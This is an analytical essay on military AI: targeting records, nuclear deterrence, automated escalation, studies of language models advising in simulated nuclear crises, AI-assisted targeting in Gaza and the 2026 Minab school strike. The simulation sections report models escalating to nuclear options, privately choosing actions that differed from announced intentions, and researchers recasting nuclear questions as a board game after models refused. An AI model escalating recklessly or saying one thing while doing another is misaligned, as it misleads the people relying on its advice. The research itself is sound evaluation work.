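In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month, US Central Command's chief technology officer said computer vision had helped to identify them. One strike hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. Airwars identified him, interviewed his brother and obtained the condolence letter the US military had sent his family.

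When Airwars and *The Independent* asked whether AI had contributed to the mistake, a spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found no indication that anyone used AI in the targeting, then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used to choose targets. There may therefore be no record of AI's role for the public to see.

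Recording AI's role in a strike is feasible. In 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said it used AI so routinely that it had created a standard label for intelligence products made with it. Militaries could attach a similar label to AI detections and keep it in the record of any resulting strike.

A label would still not explain why the software made its recommendation. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* that many machine-learning models are "black boxes" whose outputs operators cannot explain. This makes errors harder to diagnose and can obstruct investigations into possible violations of the law. An investigator can ask an analyst why a truck looked like an ammunition carrier, but may find only a number if software made the identification.

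On the other hand, analysts forget things, and they may invent better reasons afterwards. Persi Paoli and colleagues recommend making systems traceable, or at least keeping thorough documentation and forensic evidence. If an army saved the image, the version of the model, the score it gave and the name of the person who accepted it, an investigator could rerun the model on that image and test it on similar trucks, which is impossible with an analyst's judgement from two years ago. AI could therefore make targeting easier to scrutinise, but only if armies keep these records and let someone independent examine them.

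The problem is harder for rival states, because they cannot expect to see each other's records. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts AI with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from the outside. Inspectors could tell the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement exists for AI. Satellites and image-recognition software may help a government count its rival's drones, but a drone that waits for a person's approval can look exactly like one that does not.

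## Does knowing more and deciding faster make war less likely?

Governments sometimes go to war because they misjudge how strong a rival is or how hard it will fight. If AI helped both sides judge this more accurately, some of those wars might not happen. But AI could also expose weapons that a country needs to keep hidden, or speed up a crisis until its leaders lose control of it.

### How information could prevent a war

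In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments ever fight. Both sides lose something in a war, so each would do better to agree on the likely result in advance than to fight over it.

His model has two states, A and B, disputing something that they can divide, such as territory. The whole of it is worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p*. The war costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. Fighting is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If neither state likes gambling, both prefer peace to war whenever A's share of the territory, *x*, satisfies:

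*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*

As long as war costs anything, some settlement is better for both sides than fighting. Fearon's example is a dispute over $100 in which war costs each side $20 and each has an even chance of winning. War is then worth $30 on average to each side, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each is certain of victory, each thinks war is worth $80, and no division of $100 can satisfy both. The same happens if each side puts its chances at 75%, because each will demand at least $55. If better intelligence lowers both estimates to 60%, each will accept anything above $40, and a deal is possible again. At these costs, the two sides don't have to agree exactly, as long as their estimates add up to less than 140%.

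Governments could tell each other what they know, but they have reasons to bluff and to hide their plans. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that his country would not tolerate military action against Serbia. German leaders expected "some blustering" from Russia and discounted the warning. Satellites and image-recognition software help because an observer doesn't have to rely on what a rival says. They help more with counting a rival's forces than with judging its willingness to use them, which Germany misjudged in 1914.

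Who gets the information also matters. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders thought they were almost certain to win, while Japan's chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence and, according to Fearon, used it to plan an effective offensive. Japan couldn't correct Russia's overconfidence without giving away its advantage, and Russia would have had no reason to believe it anyway. The bargaining model therefore offers much stronger support for sensors that both sides have than for an intelligence lead on one side.

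Better information also does little about Fearon's other main cause of war, the inability to make binding promises. A state that expects its rival to become much stronger may attack now because it can't trust the rival to keep a bargain later. An accurate forecast of the rival's growth might even bring the attack forward.

### What happened when states got satellites

The closest historical test is the spread of reconnaissance satellites. According to *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), they gave the United States and the Soviet Union unprecedented amounts of information about each other and ended the early Cold War's shortage of intelligence.

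In *Spying from Space*, Early and Gartzke (2021) tested whether reconnaissance satellites affect conflict by combining data on which countries had them with records of militarised disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Their theory is that satellites make surprise attacks harder, so invasions are less likely to succeed and fewer governments try them. In a summary for the Lowy Institute, they conclude that space reconnaissance appears to have contributed to international stability and peace.

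The finding supports the idea that AI surveillance could prevent wars, but only indirectly. Countries did not acquire satellites at random. The first two owners also had large nuclear arsenals, which gave them and their rivals another strong reason to avoid war, and statistics can only partly separate the effect of the arsenals from that of the satellites. The data also end before machine learning transformed image analysis. The proposed mechanism is also narrower than Fearon's, since a government can lose the advantage of surprise and still overestimate its chances of winning.

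Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine shows the difference. NATO members had publicly condemned the Russian build-up. Gartzke and Early wrote before the invasion that exposure "is not always enough to inhibit aggression", although they thought it had made more aggressors scale back their plans. After the invasion, they argued that satellites were showing Ukrainian soldiers where Russia was preparing to strike. This helped Ukraine defend itself but came too late to prevent the war.

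### When exposure tempts an attacker

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could retaliate after an attack. Countries have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in hardened silos or hiding them. In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press (2017) argue that accurate weapons are making silos less protective and that better sensors are making weapons harder to hide. They conclude that the United States should improve its ability to disarm an enemy by attacking its nuclear forces ("counterforce") and avoid reducing its own arsenal.

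AI would strengthen this argument if it could search enough images and signals to find most of a country's missile launchers. In a crisis, the country with the software might be tempted to strike first. The other country, fearing this, might scatter its launchers or prepare to fire at the first warning. The first country could see those precautions as preparations for an attack, and both could end up closer to nuclear war without either wanting it.

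But a disarming strike has to be almost perfect. If an attacker has a probability *q* of finding and destroying each of *n* launchers, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of destroying them all is *q*ⁿ. With 50 launchers and a 95% chance against each, the attacker has about an 8% chance of destroying them all, and on average two or three survive. Even at 99% per launcher, there is about a 40% chance that at least one survives. In practice the outcomes may not be independent, because the same kind of decoy could fool the software at every site, or one intercepted radio network could reveal the whole force.

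Mobile launchers are harder for an attacker to target because they can move after being located. A missile might take half an hour to arrive, and in that time a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel up to 20 kilometres in any direction. It could then be anywhere in an area of about 1,250 square kilometres, although roads and terrain will narrow the search. The attacker therefore has to keep tracking every launcher, including under trees and in tunnels.

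Submarines are even harder to find. Seawater blocks light and radar, so software that finds trucks in satellite images is of little use against a submerged submarine. Navies mostly listen for submarines. AI may help them pick out a faint sound, but only if a microphone has recorded it.

The defender can also deceive the attacker. An attacker's software might find 50 launchers in a peacetime trial, but its analysts would still not know whether ten were decoys or another ten were hidden in barns.

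*Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* describes an optimistic school of thought which holds that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of nuclear retaliation is enough to put off an attacker. This is persuasive when leaders are calm and have something to lose, but less reassuring when a country is already losing a conventional war and sees its enemy finding its launchers. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) argues that deterring nuclear use in such wars will be much harder than most analysts believe.

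The danger is probably greatest for countries with small, land-based arsenals, and it exists even if the software doesn't work. No country will demonstrate exactly how well it can find its rival's launchers, since the rival would then learn how to hide them. The rival has to guess, and it may overestimate the other country's ability. In this way, AI can increase the uncertainty that leads to war in the bargaining model.

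### Escalation at machine speed

Whether speed helps leaders depends on which part of a crisis it shortens. Software that identifies a troop movement an hour sooner gives a president another hour to think, but a system that returns fire automatically leaves the president no choice about whether to fire back.

Suppose two states put automated defences on a disputed border, and each programs its system to respond to any attack with a slightly stronger one. One system misidentifies a civilian drone as military and jams it. The jamming also blinds the other side's radar, so the other system fires at the jammer. The first system then hits the launcher, and the exchange continues. If each response takes five seconds, the two sides will have exchanged 12 attacks in a minute, while the officer on duty is still trying to reach a superior.

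After the first mistake, both systems in this example do what their designers intended. The problem is how they interact, which neither army can test properly because it doesn't have the other's software. Leaders who get involved late must also work out who started the exchange, using records that may show only a series of justified replies.

No known war has started because automated systems escalated a clash without human approval. Armies can reduce that risk by letting automated defences shoot down incoming missiles but requiring a person to approve any attack on the launcher. A successful interception may even calm a crisis, because leaders face less pressure to retaliate when there are no casualties. The risk grows if both sides drop the approval requirement because they fear that the slower side will lose.

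### Why nuclear warning is a special case

In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved far more missiles.

The base-rate problem is extreme in nuclear warning. Suppose the chance of a real attack in a given year is one in a thousand, and a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but gives one false alarm a century. If the alarm goes off, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 9%. Now suppose a second, fully independent sensor detects attacks equally well and gives a false reading 1% of the time. If it also indicates an attack, the chance rises to about 91%.

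Supporters of AI in warning systems can point to that second figure. Software that compares many sensors quickly could help an officer dismiss a false alarm in time. But developers have no recordings of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so they rely on tests, exercises and simulations. The software may assign high confidence to a wrong answer when an event is unlike any of these, such as an odd reflection of sunlight. If it merges all the sensor readings into a single score, the officer may also lose the independent readings that would expose the mistake.

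Leaders can't recall a ballistic missile launched by mistake, and its target may retaliate before anyone discovers the error. Other military errors can also kill many people, but leaders usually have some chance to stop before the next strike.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). They are the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan, but not North Korea or Israel. Like the phrase "in the loop", these statements cover only the final decision, so AI may still shape the warning leaders receive, the options they consider and the estimate of what the enemy will do next.

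Outsiders also can't easily check whether a state keeps such a promise, and some states may see an advantage in breaking it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A machine programmed to retaliate would not hesitate to carry out a threat, as a leader might.

### What language models do in simulated crises

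In Payne's own study, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at the same time.

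In 95% of the games, at least one side crossed the line Payne labels tactical nuclear use, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up. Nuclear moves made opponents back down only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2's behavior changed most between scenarios. It crossed the tactical line in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step, and a rule that simulated accidents raised that choice to all-out war. The opponent saw the result but wasn't told it was an accident.

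The game's rules help explain these figures. The side that escalated further usually gained territory, enough territory won the game, and the victory conditions did not count dead civilians. The 95% figure also counts every action ranked above tactical nuclear use, including some threats, so actual nuclear strikes may have been less common. The deadlines came with different stories about what was at stake, so the effect of time pressure is hard to isolate. Twenty-one games are also too few to estimate rates precisely.

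Jensen and colleagues ran a much larger and simpler test. They gave eight models 151 crisis and arms-control scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models could choose not to escalate, to threaten conventional or nuclear force, or to use either one. The rate of choosing a nuclear option ranged from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM), and most of these choices were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, 1.9% of the time, but it also chose not to escalate more often than any other model.

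When only the order of the options changed, a model's five answers to an escalation question all agreed just 43% of the time. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. This could reflect a sensible view of North Korea's position or a stereotype from the training data, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

The language a model is prompted in can matter as much as the facts of the crisis. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power whose enemy couldn't retaliate. In one version, the nuclear power was certain to win without a strike. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 40% of English runs, but in no Japanese runs. Five other models launched in most runs whatever the language.

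Telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When told to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, it launched in 37% of runs. Each figure comes from only 30 runs, but the rise to 93% is too large to be likely by chance. An instruction unrelated to the crisis could therefore change the model's advice.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a rare comparison of language models with people. Six models and groups of American graduate students were given the same briefings and choices in four simulations, including one about Taiwan and one about Greenland. In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. Three of the simulations had a second round, in which agreement fell to 16% to 33%. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions as the crises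 continued, but the models mostly justified theirs in the language of stability and cooperation. An officer who judged the advice by its tone might miss how severe it was.

An earlier study found similar behavior. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 possible actions. All the models escalated at first, and in rare cases most chose violent or nuclear actions. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the model that escalated most was the only one that developers had not trained further on human feedback. Such training may encourage restraint, but the newer models in Payne's games still escalated.

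### What a simulation can tell a real leader

The experiments give good evidence that a model's advice can be unstable, even if the imaginary countries in them are unrealistic. A staff officer who asks a question once would not know whether the model would answer differently a minute later or in another language. It is useful to learn about this instability before a crisis.

These simulations can't show how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. Touchent presented the decision as a move in a board game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about nuclear use. A model might also refuse to answer a real officer, or an army might use a version trained not to refuse. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which uses models to test theories of conflict, does not claim that the models behave like human leaders or states.

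Human behaviour is also hard to use as a standard of comparison. No great-power crisis since 1945 has ended in nuclear use, but Payne points out that this record is short and may owe something to luck. Models could help planners explore far more crises than people have time to play, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* argues that they can offer ideas free of human bias or emotion. The claim about bias is hard to accept because wording and nationality affected the results of the newer tests.

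None of these four recent experiments measured whether a model's advice changed a human leader's decision. A better test would put experienced officers through the same crisis with and without a model, and include some runs in which the model recommends escalation for a bad reason. If the officers usually caught the mistake, unstable advice would be a minor problem. If they tended to follow it, chance variation in a model's output could influence a nuclear decision even when a government kept its promise of human control.

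## Does AI-assisted targeting spare civilians?

Most targeting decisions concern one vehicle, building or person, and armies now make thousands of them with AI. Supporters of AI targeting think it could save lives, because many civilians killed in recent wars died after someone mistook them for fighters.

### How often troops attack the wrong people

Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US military. Troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. After a gun battle, a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. A helicopter crew aimed at a convoy of women and children because it expected an attack.

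In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) recount how the research on civilian harm grew out of work on friendly fire. Analysts reconstructed each friendly fire incident from investigation reports, combat-system data and press accounts to find the step that went wrong. One incident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq also harmed civilians, because a pilot had matched information about an enemy to the wrong location. The analysts then applied the same method to civilian harm.

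In Afghanistan, US forces assumed that civilians died because they were close to a military target. They tried to reduce the harm between 2006 and 2008, but the number of incidents kept rising. Analysts found that in about half the cases the target itself was civilian. Precision-guided bombs don't help with that kind of mistake, because the wrong people have been chosen as the target.

Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites the finding alongside the number of incidents the experts studied, more than 2,000. Those incidents come from Afghanistan, Iraq, Syria, Somalia and Yemen, but "half" applies only to Afghanistan, where the enemy wore no uniform. *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis, 2013), which Lewis wrote for the US Joint Staff, notes that the Iraqi army was easier to recognise in 2003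 because it had uniforms and mostly stayed away from civilian areas. The share could therefore be quite different in a war between regular armies.

American reports have repeated the Afghan finding for more than a decade, but they draw on the same research. The true share may be higher, because if troops kill a farmer they mistake for a fighter and nobody visits the site afterwards, they will record him as a dead fighter.

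### Could better information have prevented it?

In August 2021 a US strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children. The Air Force's inspector general found that a lack of high-resolution video had contributed (Marguiles 2025, *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict*). Crootof puts more weight on confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous facts as support for what one already believes. Sharper video would make the facts less ambiguous, but an operator who expects to see a bomb may still mistake something else for one.

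Lewis's 2013 paper reports that troops in Afghanistan often attacked in self-defence because they misread someone's behaviour as hostile, such as a man digging beside a military road. Software may be able to tell a spade from a rifle, but it is much harder to tell why the man is digging. In one case, a helicopter crew had time to look from another angle and saw that the two suspected bombers were children.

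Some mistakes came from confusing signals rather than from what the troops could see. At checkpoints, soldiers used green lasers to warn drivers, but some drivers took green to mean "go", and the soldiers fired on them when they did not stop. Changing the colour of the lasers would have helped more than giving the soldiers better cameras.

The best evidence that armies can reduce these mistakes comes from changes that involved no AI. From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan tightened its guidance on airstrikes, improved training and began tracking civilian casualties properly. Civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, and Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent loss of mission effectiveness or increase in friendly casualties. USIP, the US government's peace institute, reports that international forces' share of civilian deaths fell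 from 39% in 2008 to 9% in 2012, though this is a less direct measure because it also depends on how many civilians the Taliban killed.

### Software that looks for reasons not to fire

The techniques that targeting software usually uses to search for the enemy can also be used to search for civilians. Lewis and Ilachinski propose several such tools, each designed to address a mistake they had seen repeatedly.

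Drone operators often zoom in on a target just before firing, so they may not notice a family approaching from outside the picture. Such late arrivals were one of the leading causes of civilian harm in recent US operations. Software could monitor the wider area and alert the operator when a person or vehicle entered it, so that the operator could hold fire or, with some weapons, steer the missile away. The monitored area would have to extend well beyond the blast, because if a missile takes 30 seconds to arrive, a pedestrian can walk about 40 metres in that time and a car at 40 kilometres an hour can travel more than 300.

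This tool would not detect a family inside a house, and an operator might wrongly take the lack of an alert as proof that nobody was there. Crews in Afghanistan also found a simpler remedy, zooming out before deciding to fire.

Another tool would check for swapped targets. It would compare the vehicle on the screen with earlier footage and warn the crew if the two seemed different. In the example of the truck at the farm, this could alert the crew when the tracking jumped to a similar truck carrying potatoes.

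Armies also keep no-strike lists of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Checking a target's coordinates against such a list is simple and needs no AI. Noticing a hospital that is missing from the list is harder, and image recognition could help by looking for a red cross or red crescent on the roof. An operator can miss these symbols while concentrating on a threat or using an infrared camera, which shows colours poorly. The enemy may misuse these symbols, as Iraqi forces did in 2003, so an alert should lead to a further check.

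The last tool would check for outdated information. Staff may estimate days or weeks before a strike how many civilians it would kill. Software could compare the images used for that estimate with new ones and point out, for example, cars that have since appeared outside the building. A similar comparison might flag an old record that lists a school as part of a military base. Preliminary findings suggest that this kind of error led to the strike on Minab.

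Developers can set these tools to warn readily, since a false alarm usually results in a second look or a missed strike. But crews may start ignoring a tool that warns them before every attack.

Little of this seems to be in routine use. The Maven display marks no-strike zones, and Australian forces have field-tested the recognition of protected symbols. In 2022 Lewis and Ilachinski saw no armed forces seeking equipment because it would protect civilians, and none appears to have announced since that it routinely runs the other checks. Marguiles notes that some lawyers argue the duty of constant care includes trying to use such technology.

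Even a full set of these tools would leave the larger choices to people. For instance, a commander can let fighters leave a town and attack them later on open ground, which may save more civilians than any alert. Lewis and Ilachinski consider such open-ended planning a poor fit for AI.

### The American plan to reduce mistakes

The United States designed an organisation that could have used such tools. The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan* (2022) acknowledged that planners had focused on how strikes affected the enemy and devoted fewer resources to understanding how they affected civilians.

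Under the plan, each major command would have a team to study where civilians lived and what they depended on. A team might eventually consist of an intelligence analyst, a specialist in the local population, a civil engineer and an urban planner. Intelligence officials would add information about civilians, including the movements of aid organisations, to targeting databases.

To reduce misidentification, commands would set up "red teams" that argue against the prevailing view. If analysts thought a truck was carrying ammunition, the red team would ask what else it might be carrying. The military would also standardise its terms for levels of certainty, so that "probable" meant the same to an analyst and a commander. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, with about 30 staff at first and 50 to 70 later, would study past incidents and pass on the lessons.

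The plan gave AI a modest role. Officials were to report on technologies, including machine learning, that could help reduce civilian harm. Command systems would also keep a digital record of operations for later investigations.

The Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023) made the programme standing policy. CIVIC (2024), a group that works to protect civilians in war, reports that the policy came out more than a year late, which delayed the parts of the plan that depended on it. Crootof reports that the department hired about 166 people before the next administration scrapped the programme.

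Red teams and civilian specialists need time to question a target, but developers of targeting software usually promise to save time. An army could use the saved time to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them.

### When more strikes outweigh fewer mistakes

A simple formula shows how the number of strikes affects civilian deaths:

harm = *N* × (*e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *i*)

Here *N* is the number of strikes and *e* is the share that hit a misidentified target. On average, a strike on a misidentified target kills *m* civilians, and a strike on a correctly identified target kills *i* civilians nearby.

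Suppose, using invented values, that each mistaken strike kills an average of 5 civilians (*m*) and each correct strike kills an average of 0.5 (*i*). If an army carries out 100 strikes and misidentifies 10% of its targets, the ten mistaken strikes kill 50 civilians and the 90 correct ones kill 45. About half of the 95 deaths come from misidentification, much as in Afghanistan.

If AI halves the error rate to 5% and allows the army to strike 300 targets, the 15 mistaken strikes kill 75 civilians and the 285 correct ones kill about 143, or about 218 in total. Average civilian deaths per strike fall from 0.95 to 0.725, but the army carries out three times as many strikes. Total deaths exceed the earlier level if the army carries out more than about 131 strikes.

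Even if AI identified every target correctly, 200 strikes would kill 100 civilians, more than the original 95. Human Rights Watch describes a British targeting system, Project ASGARD, that its backers presented in a 2025 exercise as a way to double the army's lethality. If that meant twice as many strikes, under these assumptions the army would also have to reduce the deaths around correctly identified targets to keep total civilian deaths from rising. If AI halved both the error rate and those incidental deaths, the army could carry out about 195 strikes before civilian deaths rose above 95.

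Supporters can reasonably object that comparing 300 strikes with 100 is fair only if the army would otherwise have left the other 200 targets alone. Perhaps it would have attacked all 300 anyway, over three months instead of one. In that case, the old method would have killed 285 people, compared with 218 using AI. A shorter war could also spare people who would have died from hunger, disease or enemy attacks.

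The extra strikes might also replace cruder ones. If each of the 200 replaced an artillery barrage that would have killed one civilian, the total without AI would have been 295 civilian deaths. In this example, AI saves lives overall if the replaced attacks would have killed more than about 0.6 civilians each on average.

These replies work best when an army has a fixed set of targets and stops once it has hit them, and are weaker if faster software keeps adding to the list. Armies usually attack the most important targets first, so strikes on later additions are likely to bring less military advantage without being any safer for the people living nearby.

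The Iran campaign fits parts of both arguments. Klare reports that US officials say Maven's speed helped disable Iran's forces quickly and prevent their recovery. According to the White House, the 13,000 targets included more than 2,000 for command and control, 1,500 for air defence and 1,450 in the industrial base, leaving roughly 8,000 of other kinds. The White House called all the targets legitimate, but journalists reported visible destruction of civilian facilities. A proper test would compare civilian deaths, both per strike and in total, with and without the software. The United States does not appear to have published such a comparison.

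### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, is the best-known case of an army using AI to produce large numbers of targets. The Gospel system recommended buildings and other structures to attack, and the Lavender system assessed people.

Gospel helped with a shortage of targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 in one day.

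Most of the public account of Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had trained the system on information about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Lavender then gave nearly everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Being in a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often could raise the score.

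Officers set the score at which someone became a potential target. A lower threshold produced a longer list, and at its peak the list had 37,000 names.

According to the officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names, found that Lavender had identified about 90% of them correctly, and then approved its wide use. If the same error rate held for the full list, about 3,700 of the people on it had little or no connection to an armed group. Some had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so this figure does not show how many of them were killed.

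The officers also said that another program, "Where's Daddy?", alerted them when a listed man entered his family home, and that the army often bombed him there because he was easier to find. They said that in the early weeks commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior one. For junior militants, they said, the army preferred unguided bombs, which were cheaper.

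The Israeli military rejected the main claims. It told *The Guardian*, which published the officers' accounts at the same time, that it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently and officers to weigh the expected civilian harm. A database can also hold scores, so the military's description of Lavender does little to resolve the dispute. The more important disagreement is about how carefully people checked the names.

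### Did the checks take seconds?

One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Checking all 37,000 names at that speed would take about 206 hours of work. Spending an hour on each name would take one analyst about 18 years.

Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, call the reports that people had only seconds to decide "likely incorrect" and say the use of Lavender instead reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had accepted. The claim appears in a footnote to a study of American cadets and relies on a 2024 *Washington Post* article, so it adds no new evidence from Gaza. But the Israeli officers spoke anonymously, and one man's account may not describe every unit.

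The two explanations are also compatible. If commanders accept a lower level of confidence, the list grows, and analysts have less time for each name unless the army assigns more people to the work.

### What commanders permitted

The decisions that the officers described can be separated from the software's part in them.

| Step | What the software reportedly did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
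| Listing people | Scored their resemblance to known militants | How high a score was enough |
| Checking names | Supplied the name for review | What evidence to examine, and for how long |
| Finding the person | Sent an alert when he entered his home | Whether to attack him there |
| Attacking | Helped estimate how many civilians were present | Which bomb to use and how many deaths to accept |

If commanders accept many civilian deaths per target, the accuracy of the target list has little effect on the total. Suppose every strike on a home kills ten bystanders and one target in ten is a misidentified civilian. In 100 strikes, 1,000 bystanders and ten misidentified civilians die. Perfect software would save ten of those 1,010 people, while a rule that kept bystander deaths to one per strike would save 900.

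Later reporting supports the view that commanders' permissions mattered greatly. In December 2024 *The New York Times* described an order, issued within hours of the Hamas attack, that let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said its conduct was lawful.

In April 2025 the same newspaper reported that Israel had used an AI audio tool to help locate Ibrahim Biari, a Hamas commander. The October 2023 strike that killed him also killed more than 125 civilians, by one monitoring group's count. By this account, the tool helped find the intended target, so the civilian deaths were incidental harm.

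In August 2025, *The Guardian*, +972 and Local Call reported on an Israeli intelligence database of named militants. That May, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health authorities had counted about 53,000 deaths. If everyone else killed was a civilian, civilians made up about 83% of the dead. The military disputed the figures. The true share could be lower, because the database omits fighters whom Israel could not name, or higher, because the health authorities' count omits many bodies under rubble. The 83% figure covers attacks made with and without AI, so it cannot show how many deaths AI contributed to.

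Software could also underestimate how many civilians a strike would kill. In June 2026 Human Rights Watch repeated its finding that Israel had used four digital tools in Gaza that relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. One used mobile phone locations to monitor whether people had left an area. When a family's phones run out of power, such a tool may count the family as gone. An officer could then approve a strike that appears to be within the limit on civilian deaths but kills far more people than the limit allows.

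Crootof argues that the Pentagon should fix its own decision-making instead of blaming AI, and the Gaza reports give a similar reason to hold commanders responsible for the limits they set on civilian deaths. But those limits applied to each target, so their effect depended on how many targets the army had. Accepting 20 civilian deaths for a junior militant would have done much less damage if the army's list had contained a few hundred names instead of 37,000.

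## What went wrong in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The main US targeting database still listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces. The target itself was wrong, whereas many of the civilians reported killed in Gaza were bystanders near someone the Israeli army meant to hit.

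The Pentagon investigated the strike but does not appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026. Most of the public account comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, especially for a Bloomberg investigation that the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

### A base that became a school

The building once belonged to the Guard base beside it. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall was built between them between 2013 and 2016. Bloomberg found that the school's separate entrances were probably complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website and posted on social media.

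In 2019 an American analyst studying possible targets noticed that the site had changed and left a remark in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the official database the military uses to develop targets, according to an earlier Bloomberg report (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike*, 2026). Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated the database.

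The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An automated replacement is years behind schedule. Old records were already a known problem. Some of the target data the US used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

### A thousand targets in a day

In late February the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault, and planners looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's findings and other reports, writes that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days. If they worked around the clock for three days, they would have had to approve one about every four minutes. Several teams could work at once, so each target may have received more time.

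US forces hit at least 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about three times their average of roughly 340 a day over the first 38 days.

The Maven Smart System made this pace easier to reach. Officials told Bloomberg that in past conflicts, staff had spent hours preparing a list of proposed targets and assessing how each one served the operation's aims. Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. The Minab record went into the system still under its old label, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

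People then reviewed the target. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the usual practice for fixed targets. Central Command maintains a list built up over decades, military lawyers scrutinise it, and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Target vetting, a check of the underlying intelligence, is optional. It is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for the school, although a former senior intelligence official said skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

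According to The New Indian Express, confidence in the military label stayed high at every stage. Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites sources who said senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

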